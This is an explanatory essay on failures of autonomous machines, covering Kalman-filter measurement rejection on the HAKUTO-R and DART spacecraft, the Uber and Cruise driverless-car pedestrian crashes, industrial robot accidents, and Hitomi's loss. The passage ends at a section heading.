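The Tokyo company ispace tried to land its first HAKUTO-R craft in the Moon's Atlas crater on 25 April 2023. SpaceNews reports that the height calculated from the lander's inertial unit, which tracks the craft's motion, had come to match the laser rangefinder's reading before the lander crossed the crater's rim.

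According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the ground beneath the lander dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. The software treated the difference between the measured and estimated altitudes as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's altitude data from then on. The lander finished its braking as planned, upright and moving at less than 1 metre a second, but it was about 5 kilometres up when its estimated altitude was zero. At 1 metre a second it would have needed 83 minutes to reach the ground, and it ran out of fuel long before that.

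Before ispace announced the cause, radio amateurs used the Doppler shift of the lander's signal to work out how the descent ended. In *Analysis of HAKUTO-R Spacecraft Landing on the Moon, 2023-Apr-25*, Cardona, Estévez and colleagues (2023) found that the lander was in free fall for the last 88 seconds. In lunar gravity, a fall of 5 kilometres takes about 79 seconds and ends at 127 metres a second, so their figure roughly matches ispace's account and the impact speed of more than 100 metres a second reported by SpaceNews.

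The software misread what the jump meant. An inertial unit has no information about the ground, while a rangefinder measures the distance to whatever lies below. Over a plain the two heights change together, but over a crater rim they part even if both instruments are working perfectly. The lander could not have climbed 3 kilometres in moments, so the jump was impossible as movement and quite ordinary as terrain. (The rim accounts for only about 3 of the 5 kilometres of error, and ispace's release does not explain the rest.)

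The rule was deliberate, and Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said that it made the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". It might have done no harm at the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. The company changed the site to Atlas after its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, dates the change to a month before the December 2022 launch, while Pultarova (2023), in *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, dates it to several months before. Draper, an American engineering firm, developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

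The company's second lander crashed in June 2025, and this time the sensor really was at fault. ispace (2025) found that the rangefinder began giving valid readings too late for the lander to slow down, and traced the cause to the instrument's hardware. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the lander was still moving at 42 metres a second when its telemetry stopped 193 metres up. Designers therefore do need protection against bad sensors, but the 2023 rule was flawed because one large difference counted as sufficient proof of a fault. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software fixes made after the first crash were successful, although the second lander was heading for a lava plain, which was an easier test than Atlas.

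### DART: restarting from a biased sensor

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) went into Earth orbit on 15 April 2005 to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, without help from the ground. (NASA later gave the same name to a different craft, which it deliberately crashed into an asteroid.) DART navigated with GPS receivers on both craft while it was far from the satellite, and a laser sensor was to take over at close range.

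NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a reset rule. When the estimated and measured positions differed by too much, the software discarded its estimates of position and speed and restarted them from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's speed reading was always off by about 0.6 metres a second. The following cycle then repeated about every three minutes for the rest of the mission:

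1. The reset put the wrong speed into the estimate.
2. The estimated position drifted away from the measured one. With no correction at all, an error of 0.6 metres a second adds up to 108 metres in three minutes.
3. The difference crossed the limit, and the software reset itself again with the same wrong speed.

The guidance system kept firing the thrusters to correct positions that were false, and fuel use climbed well above the plan.

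A higher gain would have broken the cycle by pulling the estimate back towards the measured position. In the simplified filter above, a speed error of 0.6 metres a second leaves the estimated height 3 metres off at a gain of 0.2 and 30 metres off at 0.02. DART's engineers had lowered the gain late in development, and nobody tested the new value properly. The investigation board later found from preflight test data that the original gain would have stopped the repeated resets.

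The tests missed the biased speed because most of the team thought the software did not use the receiver's speed reading. The team therefore simulated a receiver that measured speed perfectly, and never installed a fix for the known error. The specification required the software to tolerate speed errors of up to 2 metres a second, but the software failed with an error of less than 1 metre a second. A test at the specified limit should have revealed this.

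NASA reported in a 2020 bulletin that it had flown extended Kalman filters, which are suited to nonlinear problems, on well over a hundred missions without a failure ever being attributed to one. DART makes that record less reassuring. In its overview, NASA does not name DART's type of filter, but it blames the gain and the reset rule, and the designer of any such filter has to choose both.

A large difference between a measurement and the machine's own estimate does not by itself show which one is wrong. HAKUTO-R's software treated such a difference as a sensor error, and Schiaparelli's designers had also assumed in advance that the radar would be at fault. DART's software treated it as an error in the estimate.

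### Why DART's collision avoidance did not work

The laser sensor could measure the direction to MUBLCOM from up to 500 metres away, and the distance as well from within 200 metres. But the software would switch on the distance measurements only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The craft needed accurate navigation before it could use its accurate sensor to measure distance. A rule based on the sensor itself, such as switching when it returned several consistent distances, would have removed that requirement.

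DART kept receiving increasingly accurate measurements of the satellite's direction but no reliable distance, so it steered straight at the satellite. Its collision avoidance started 83 seconds before impact but used the same faulty estimate of position and speed as the guidance system. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 metres a second, while its software estimated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was retreating at 0.3 metres a second. The speed error of 1.8 metres a second was three times the receiver's bias.

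If the closing speed was steady, DART was about 125 metres from the satellite when collision avoidance started, so a correct distance estimate might have left time to turn away. The board recommended that future rendezvous craft have collision sensing "completely independent" of their main navigation sensors. A second program that reads the same estimate is not independent, because any error in the estimate affects both programs.

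Operators could not intervene. DART was in Earth orbit, a fraction of a second away by radio, but it had no means of receiving commands because it was designed to demonstrate autonomy. Operators noticed the navigation trouble within the first eight hours and the heavy fuel use after that. DART collided with MUBLCOM just under 11 hours into the mission. A few minutes later it registered its fuel as exhausted, with about 30% still in the tank, and retired itself. MUBLCOM survived and returned to service.

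### Where to set the limit

A tighter limit rejects more bad readings but also more good ones. A filter with its limit set at twice the typical difference discards about one good reading in 22, compared with one in 370 at three times the typical difference. No ordinary adjustment to the limit would have saved HAKUTO-R. In the worked example, a jump of 3,000 metres is 45 times the limit, and a limit loose enough to accept it would also accept almost any faulty reading.

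Improving the prediction is better. With a map of the ground, the software can predict that the range will jump by 3 kilometres at the rim, so a correct reading will be close to the prediction. The map helps only if the estimate of the lander's horizontal position is also right, since a craft that is behind schedule will reach the rim later than predicted and reject good readings until it gets there. Terrain-relative navigation estimates the position by matching camera images of the ground to a map. A comparison of recent landers by Japan's space agency, JAXA (2024), lists image matching for its own SLIM lander and none for the first HAKUTO-R. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) includes terrain-relative navigation among seven recommendations, and the company says it will install a system already in development.

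Another option is to weaken a suspicious reading instead of discarding it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for its estimates of rotation and direction of travel. The further a reading lies beyond the limit, the larger the error the filter assigns to it, so its pull on the estimate stays small but never reaches zero. Applied to the example above, with *P* = 100 and *R* = 400, the rule works like this for a difference of 3,000 metres:

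- The squared difference divided by (*P* + *R*) is 18,000, which is 2,000 times the limit of 9 (three squared).
- The filter multiplies *R* by 2,000, to 800,000.
- The gain falls to about 0.000125, and the reading moves the estimate by about 37 centimetres.

A single wild reading barely changes the estimate. If the readings stay consistent with each other, the estimate eventually reaches the value they indicate, but with *P* unchanged this takes about 4,000 readings. At ten readings a second, that is nearly seven minutes, too long for a landing. The same paper keeps a strict rejection test for another kind of measurement, with a tight limit chosen by trial and error in simulations. This is practical, but the limit is only as good as the simulated conditions, and HAKUTO-R's simulations did not adequately represent the terrain around Atlas.

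### What to do after rejecting a reading

Blocking a sensor permanently makes sense if it has failed. Before deciding that it has, the software can compare the rejected readings with each other. After HAKUTO-R passed the crater rim, its rangefinder should have kept giving heights that were a few kilometres above the estimate and fell in step with the lander's descent. A broken sensor would be unlikely to produce such an orderly series.

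Hoffmann, Gorinevsky and colleagues (2007) propose a general form of this check for craft that navigate relative to each other. Several estimators run side by side, each based on a different fault or on no fault, and the software selects the one that best fits the data. For HAKUTO-R, one estimator could have modeled a broken rangefinder and another a working rangefinder over lower ground. The first would have predicted a touchdown that didn't happen, but that error would have appeared too late, after the lander had spent its fuel slowing down at the wrong height. The software would have needed to choose between the estimators soon after the lander passed the rim.

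Accepting a sensor's readings again after rejecting them also carries risk, as DART's resets show. Each reset brought back the same wrong speed, and the software did not treat the repetition as a sign that resetting wasn't working. A designer could allow one reset and require a different source for the next. NASA's bulletin recommends keeping a backup estimate that no measurement has changed since it was started. Such a backup drifts over time, so it is better suited to a restart than to a long flight.

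Independent sensors make it easier to tell whether a new measurement or the machine's own estimate is wrong. Orbital Express, a pair of American spacecraft that practised docking in 2007, carried four sensors for relative navigation, including the type flown on DART (Pinson, Howard and Heaton, *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor*). When a sensor computer malfunctioned that May, the active craft moved itself to a safe location until the team could join the two again (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, *Boeing's Orbital Express System Performs an Industry First*). It is unclear which sensors guided that move, so the episode only suggests that having several helped. Better sensors also cost money. After its second crash, ispace estimated that choosing new landing sensors and expanding the tests would add as much as 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions.

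Operators on the ground can also settle a disagreement between a measurement and the estimate, if the designers let them. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a switch with three positions for each type of measurement. "Accept" applies the rejection test, "inhibit" discards every reading, and "force" uses every reading whatever the test finds. According to NASA's bulletin, operators should also be able to change the filter's settings from the ground. On DART, a command restoring the old gain might have been enough if the operators had found the cause in the few hours they had. A "force" command takes only 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, but ispace's controllers would have had to send it before the lander used up its fuel. Forcing also removes the protection of the rejection test, so an operator who wrongly trusts a faulty sensor will feed its errors into the estimate.

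### How each failure would show in telemetry

Operators can often tell these failures apart by the pattern of differences between readings and predictions. The table gives patterns deduced from the failure mechanisms, since the full telemetry is not public.

| Failure | Differences over time | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| *P* too small (worked example) | Slow growth in one direction, then steady growth with every reading rejected | The filter reports a very small uncertainty |
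| HAKUTO-R, 2023 | One jump of about 3 km, then a lasting gap | Altitude of zero, no touchdown, engines still firing |
| DART, 2005 | Growth, then a sudden drop, about every three minutes | Rising count of resets; high fuel use |
| HAKUTO-R, 2025 | None until late, for lack of valid readings | Speed too high for the height |

These patterns are visible only if the spacecraft sends the rejected readings as well as the accepted ones. Carpenter and D'Souza ask for regular reports of the full estimate, its uncertainty and the results of the rejection test, and for a copy of the filter on the ground that can reproduce the onboard filter's behavior. Sending only an average of the accepted differences between reading and estimate would save bandwidth, but *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the test distorts such statistics even when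 the filter is working perfectly. With a limit of two standard deviations, for example, the accepted differences have a variance about 23% below the true one, because the largest are missing. On HAKUTO-R, an average of accepted rangefinder readings would have stopped updating at the crater rim, and its last value would have looked normal.

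## Recognising people near a moving machine

The spacecraft in the earlier cases had to estimate their own position and speed. A car in traffic must also identify the objects around it and predict where they will go. Much of the software for this learns from labelled examples, but engineers still decide what the machine does with each output. In two well-documented accidents with driverless cars, the sensors detected the pedestrian seconds before the impact, but later steps in the software went wrong.

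### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

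The software labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". The label usually determined the object's goal, so the software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It then predicted each object's path from its goal and earlier positions.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that when an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new. The software could not work out speed or direction from a single position. If the new label was "other", the software also assigned the object no goal, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

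| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
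| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software detects an emergency |

Herzberg was walking across the road all this time. Two positions a second apart, the second 1.4 metres closer to the car's lane, would have been enough to show someone crossing at walking pace.

Even when the label had lasted long enough for the software to use a little history, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it still predicted that she would move along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, since its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had reason to expect such people. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, notes that the company trained its safety drivers to look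 out for jaywalkers, and that the drivers regularly encountered them during testing.

### A second without braking

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, to let the software check the hazard or the safety driver take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was a persistence check like the one applied to Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors, but the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

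When the delay ended, the software braked fully only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and it could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed from 63 to about 56 km/h. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 37 km/h.

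An earlier prediction would have helped more than either change. When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 50 metres from her. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the original limits.

Uber relied mainly on the safety driver in an emergency, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up for 5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for cutting the crew from two people to one and for rarely monitoring the one who remained. People who watch a machine work correctly for hours tend to stop watching closely, and the investigators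 saw her distraction as typical of this.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would have provided a second check that did not depend on how Uber's software classified her.

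### Cruise in San Francisco: a frontal impact read as a side collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody on board to take over. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. It stopped, then drove off again with her underneath. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

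| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal; the robotaxi is doing 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has sped up to 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the next lane |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her continuously |
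| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The software determined the type of collision from the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. This contributed to an error in her estimated position, and the software registered a side collision.

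The label determined what the car did next. Robotaxi designers aim for a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a further crash. After a scrape along the side, leaving the traffic lane makes sense because other cars could hit a stationary one. But leaving the lane is safe only if nobody is in the way, and this car had already reached the safest state available when it stopped at 1.78 seconds. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

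There was more evidence of the pedestrian while the car was moving. At 3.8 seconds, its left front wheel spun against her body, and a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. It treated the spinning wheel as a problem with the car's motion and eventually stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

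A human driver would have known much more than the car did, despite having worse sensors. The driver would have seen the Nissan hit a woman a few metres away and watched her fall into the lane, then felt the car strike her and ride over something. If the driver could no longer see her, the obvious place to look would have been under the car. Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, conceded that an attentive driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

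The first impact is more disputed. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman replies that the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for other road users hitting each other. By Exponent's own figures, the last chance to avoid her came 0.78 seconds before the impact. Stopping from the robotaxi's speed in 6.6 metres takes a steady deceleration of about 5.2 metres per second squared, which leaves some room for a braking delay.

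Koopman's argument is stronger. Few human drivers would have reacted in that fraction of a second, but many would have slowed down earlier, when they saw somebody stranded in the road. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but because of it the car was going faster when she came back into the lane.

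Remote assistants could have stopped the car from dragging the pedestrian if it had waited for them. They connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second. In the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, one assistant recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over.

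Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said that a vehicle with the updated software would have remained stationary. NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation after Cruise had left the business, which had failed partly because of how the company disclosed the dragging.

### The South Korean packing robot

In November 2023 a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man in his forties against a conveyor belt. He worked for a robotics company and had come to check the machine. Police said the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified him as a box, according to a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times (2023).

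The police gave a different account the next day. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), an unnamed officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The machine was simple and had sensors for detecting boxes. Security footage indicated that the man had approached it holding a box, which had probably triggered the arm. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) reports that the police thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault.

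On the second account, the sensor correctly detected a box. The error was that detecting a box was enough to move the arm, with no check on who was holding it. The robot seems to have had no way to tell a man from a box, which it would need in order to mistake one for the other. The evidence is limited to police statements from the first two days. These cannot settle the cause, but they support "the robot did not detect people" better than "the robot took a man for a box".

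Older cases had similar causes. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a worker at an Australian fertiliser factory who got through a gap in a fence while the robot still had power. He accidentally set off a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against steel rollers. In Britain, a robotic packing arm killed Andrew Tibbott in 2017 while he was trying to clean a sensor. According to CPS's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee*, somebody had deliberately disabled or bypassed the fencing and the automatic power cut-off two years earlier. In both places, a cut-off that works whenever anyone steps inside would have been a simpler remedy than better recognition software, because it does not have to recognise a person.

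### Errors in 262 robot accidents

In *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in 262 accident reports: 200 from an earlier study, 54 from the US workplace safety regulator's database and 8 from web searches. They read each report line by line, coded its errors, and built a network that linked a human error to a robot error whenever both appeared in the same accident.

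| Errors by people | Errors by robots |
|---|---|
| Procedure, such as leaving the power on during maintenance | System failure, such as a faulty sensor |
| Intrusion, such as entering without permission | Safeguarding failure, such as no protective stop |
| Operation, such as starting the robot by accident | Operational error, such as an unexpected movement |
| Situation awareness, such as taking a paused robot for a stopped one | Design flaw, such as poor stability |

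In one particularly common combination, the worker had not properly locked out the power (switched it off and secured the switch so that nobody could turn it back on), and the robot could not detect a person and stop. Workers often went in thinking the robot was inactive, and this misjudgement appeared alongside nine different robot errors. Workers can therefore misread robots too, because a robot waiting for its next box looks much like one without power.

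The study counts a missing safety function as a robot error because it measures robots against international standards. This makes sense for prevention, but it means "robot error" covers many machines that did exactly what they were programmed to do. The scheme also includes misidentifying a worker as an object, as one possible result of a sensor failure.

The sample contains only accidents, most of them selected by another team, so it can't be used to estimate how often people enter a robot's cell and come out unharmed. A pairing that is common in the sample may also be common in cells where nothing goes wrong. Guo and colleagues add that the reports contain little information about management or about why workers acted as they did.

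### School buses and dark traffic signals

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. This rule doesn't apply when the lights are off. A driverless car therefore has to recognise the bus, read its signals and apply the rule, sometimes before any child is in view.

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly failed to recognise people near them. On 17 November 2025 the company finished updating its cars to fix a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses, and it filed a recall in December. NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked on 6 November 2026. Its query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted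 Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, according to which "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update.

That is good evidence that the fix did not end the problem, but it can't show whether the fix helped. If there were 8 incidents in the two months before an update and 12 in the following year, most would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from four a month to one. A fair comparison would also allow for the size of the fleet and the number of school buses it met.

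*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. It also reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is weaker evidence than a record of no incidents, because someone has to notice a violation and cite it.

A dark traffic signal is harder to interpret, because the car must infer what to do from the absence of light. In most US states, drivers must treat a signal without power as an all-way stop. When a power cut in San Francisco put many signals out in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could treat a dark signal as a stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. A request from one car causes little trouble, but too many cars sent requests at once.

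NHTSA is also examining other companies' cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Texas, some with stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026. NHTSA (2026) is also considering a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones, but it is based on three videos and the agency has made no finding.

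### Comparing these machines with human drivers

A list of failures doesn't show whether people would have done better over the same distance. According to the report Cruise filed, the 2023 crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than 8 million kilometres. If such injuries occur at random, one in that distance is compatible with a true rate from one in 1.4 million kilometres to one in about 320 million (the 95% range). The rate for human drivers on the same streets very probably falls within that range, so the record could not show whether Cruise's cars or human drivers were safer.

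The count also depends on who is counting. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which involved injuries. That is about one collision for every 220 conflicts. However, Cruise selected the reports, and neither document explains how its total relates to the other's.

Waymo has driven much farther. Its own researchers reported in 2025 that over about 91 million kilometres, its cars had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have in the same places. The school-bus incidents are consistent with that result, because passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. Human drivers also do this tens of millions of times a year in the United States, according to estimates based on bus drivers' counts.

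A low average error rate can still hide an error that no attentive person would make, such as driving on after running somebody over. Cars that run the same software also share its errors, so a fleet can repeat the same mistake in the same situation until the company corrects it.

### Keeping the history when the label changes

An object's past positions don't depend on what it is, so software can store them separately from its label and keep the measured speed and direction when the label changes from "vehicle" to "bicycle". Uber made this change after the Tempe crash. The company then replayed the crash's sensor data through its new software and reported that the software would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. The new version included other changes, so the replay can't show how much the preserved history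 contributed.

Keeping a record of a person's earlier positions can also cause errors. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and a different person emerges, software that joins the two tracks will calculate a speed that neither person had. The designer can have the software briefly consider both possibilities, one person or two, and plan for the more dangerous one. Discarding the history every time prevents false joins, but it also removes the evidence that would show someone crossing.

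### Treating an unknown object as a possible person

Uber's software assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, which favours predicting a clear road. A more cautious approach is to predict the path the object would take if it were a person, and to slow down if that path crosses the car's.

The machine's first response can be mild. If the car in Tempe had begun slowing at 2 metres per second squared when it was about 80 metres away, 4.2 seconds before the impact, it would have reached the point of impact about 1.3 seconds later than it did. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed another 64 centimetres to get clear, and at walking pace she would have covered almost three times that distance in that time.

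A car that slows for objects it has not yet identified will also slow for plastic bags and patches of steam. Uber reported no rise in false emergency braking after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a loop about 1.6 kilometres long. At motorway speed, a car that brakes hard for a bag may cause a crash behind it. This is a reason to match braking to the strength of the evidence, slowing gently while the label is uncertain and braking fully once a collision looks likely.

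Stopping a robot arm in a fenced cell usually causes little disruption, so the arm can stop for anything unexpected. If it kept moving whenever its sensors detected a box, it would also keep moving when a person carried one in. A safer rule is to stop the arm whenever the sensors detect anything entering the cell other than a box on the belt.

### Checking for a person before moving again

After an impact, the software should account for everyone who was nearby before the car moves. Applied to the Cruise crash, the rule might work like this:

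1. Stop and hold the brakes after any impact, whatever type of collision the software has registered.
2. List every person the sensors tracked within 10 metres during the last 10 seconds.
3. Find each of them again, clear of the car.
4. If anyone is missing, stay still and send remote staff the video, including the views along the sides of the car.
5. Move only when everyone is accounted for or a human has confirmed that the way is clear.

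The pedestrian in San Francisco would have been on the list, because the software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. It would not have found her again, so the car would have stayed where it was. A stationary car can block an ambulance or get hit from behind, but Koopman favours a brief wait for remote help, and the assistants' connection time suggests that the wait could often be short.

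A list of tracked people will miss anyone the sensors never identified, so the rule also has to cover unidentified objects that the car has hit. Cruise's software did brake because something was in the road ahead and might be a person, but two seconds later the car drove off without establishing what it had hit.

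## Choosing what the machine does when something seems wrong

Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a fallback, the behaviour a machine switches to when its software determines that it cannot safely continue. A fallback is a command that the software issues without anyone reviewing it first. It usually relies on the same sensors, state estimate and stored settings as the rest of the machine's behaviour, so if one of those caused the problem, the fallback may make it worse.

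Japan's X-ray telescope Hitomi broke apart in 2016 after its safe mode fired the thrusters with wrong settings. NASA's asteroid probe NEAR survived a faulty fallback procedure in 1998, but it lost 29 kilograms of fuel and reached its asteroid 13 months late.

### Stopping, carrying on or waiting for people

A robot arm in a fenced cell can usually stop. A car with a failed camera might keep driving in a limited way, for example by moving slowly to the roadside. A spacecraft coasting between planets normally goes into safe mode and waits for its operators.

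Stopping is not always safe. A spacecraft that reaches a planet is moving too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it, so it has to brake by firing its engines, which is called an orbit-insertion burn. According to Physics World's *MESSENGER spacecraft enters Mercury orbit*, NASA's MESSENGER fired its engines for 15 minutes to slow down by 862 metres a second. Suppose a similar craft arrives 500 metres a second too fast for capture (an invented figure) and slows steadily by about 57 metres a second every minute. If it stops the burn after eight minutes because something seems wrong, it will still be moving too fast to enter orbit.

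| Engine stops after | Speed lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 287 m/s | Still 213 m/s too fast; the craft flies past |
| 8.7 minutes | 500 m/s | The borderline |
| 12 minutes | 690 m/s | Captured, in a longer orbit than planned |
| 15 minutes | 862 m/s | Captured as planned |

(The calculation ignores the fact that the speed needed for capture changes as the craft moves.)

If a computer fails in the fifth minute of an orbit-insertion burn, the software should switch to the spare and resume the burn. It should stop only if continuing would be worse than missing the planet, for instance because the engine is pushing the craft towards the surface. The right fallback can change within a few minutes, so the software needs a correct record of how much speed the craft has lost.

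### Hitomi: correcting a rotation that did not exist

JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the spacecraft's loss from telemetry and simulations. Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which have a small, nearly constant error called a bias. Its navigation filter estimated the bias by comparing the gyroscope readings with those of a star tracker, a camera that determines orientation from the stars. The filter then subtracted the bias from the gyroscope readings.

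Early on 26 March 2016, Japanese time, Hitomi turned towards a new target. The filter restarted with a high gain so that it would settle quickly and leave more time for observing. This briefly produced a bias estimate that was far too large, as it had after earlier turns. On those occasions the star tracker's readings soon brought the estimate down. This time the star tracker dropped out, probably because it had too few bright stars to follow, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The error then fed on itself:

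1. The telescope was pointing steadily, so its gyroscopes read roughly zero. The software subtracted the false bias and calculated that Hitomi was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour.
2. It cancelled this rotation with the reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a spacecraft by changing speed, and so set Hitomi really rotating. The gyroscopes now read 21.7, the software subtracted 21.7, and the result was zero.
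3. The star tracker was working again about four minutes after the filter's restart. But the software rejected any star tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the estimate needs only 2 minutes 46 seconds to go wrong by that much, so the software kept rejecting correct readings.

Hitomi also had a Sun sensor, but its fault protection instead calculated the Sun's direction from the false orientation, much as DART's collision avoidance shared a false estimate with the guidance system. The designers did not use the sensor because it was accurate only within 20 degrees, whereas normal observing allowed angles of up to 30, so a check based on it might have interrupted observations with needless safe modes. They relied on operators to notice a long run of rejected star tracker readings. According to Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners &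 Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory*, three ground contacts showed clear signs of trouble, but engineers had no specific instructions for this case and did not respond.

If the rotation began at 04:10 and its rate stayed constant, the drift is 21.7 degrees multiplied by the hours since then:

| Time (Japan) | Event | Hours | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:49 | First contact after the error | 1.65 | 36° |
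| 07:31 | Second contact | 3.35 | 73° |
| 09:52 | Third contact | 5.70 | 124° |
| about 10:08 | Safe mode starts using thrusters | 5.97 | 129° |

The assumption holds only until the thrusters took over, about half an hour before the telescope broke up. It fits the telemetry reasonably well, since JAXA gives an angle of about 123 degrees between the panels' normal direction and the Sun at the end of the third contact, when the calculated drift is 128. (The two need not match exactly, because Hitomi did not have to start out facing the Sun squarely.)

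The designers had considered an automatic response for when the Sun was more than 41 degrees off, but dropped it. If the telescope started out facing the Sun, the drift would have passed that limit at about 06:03, four hours before the thrusters fired.

### Why Hitomi's safe mode made it spin

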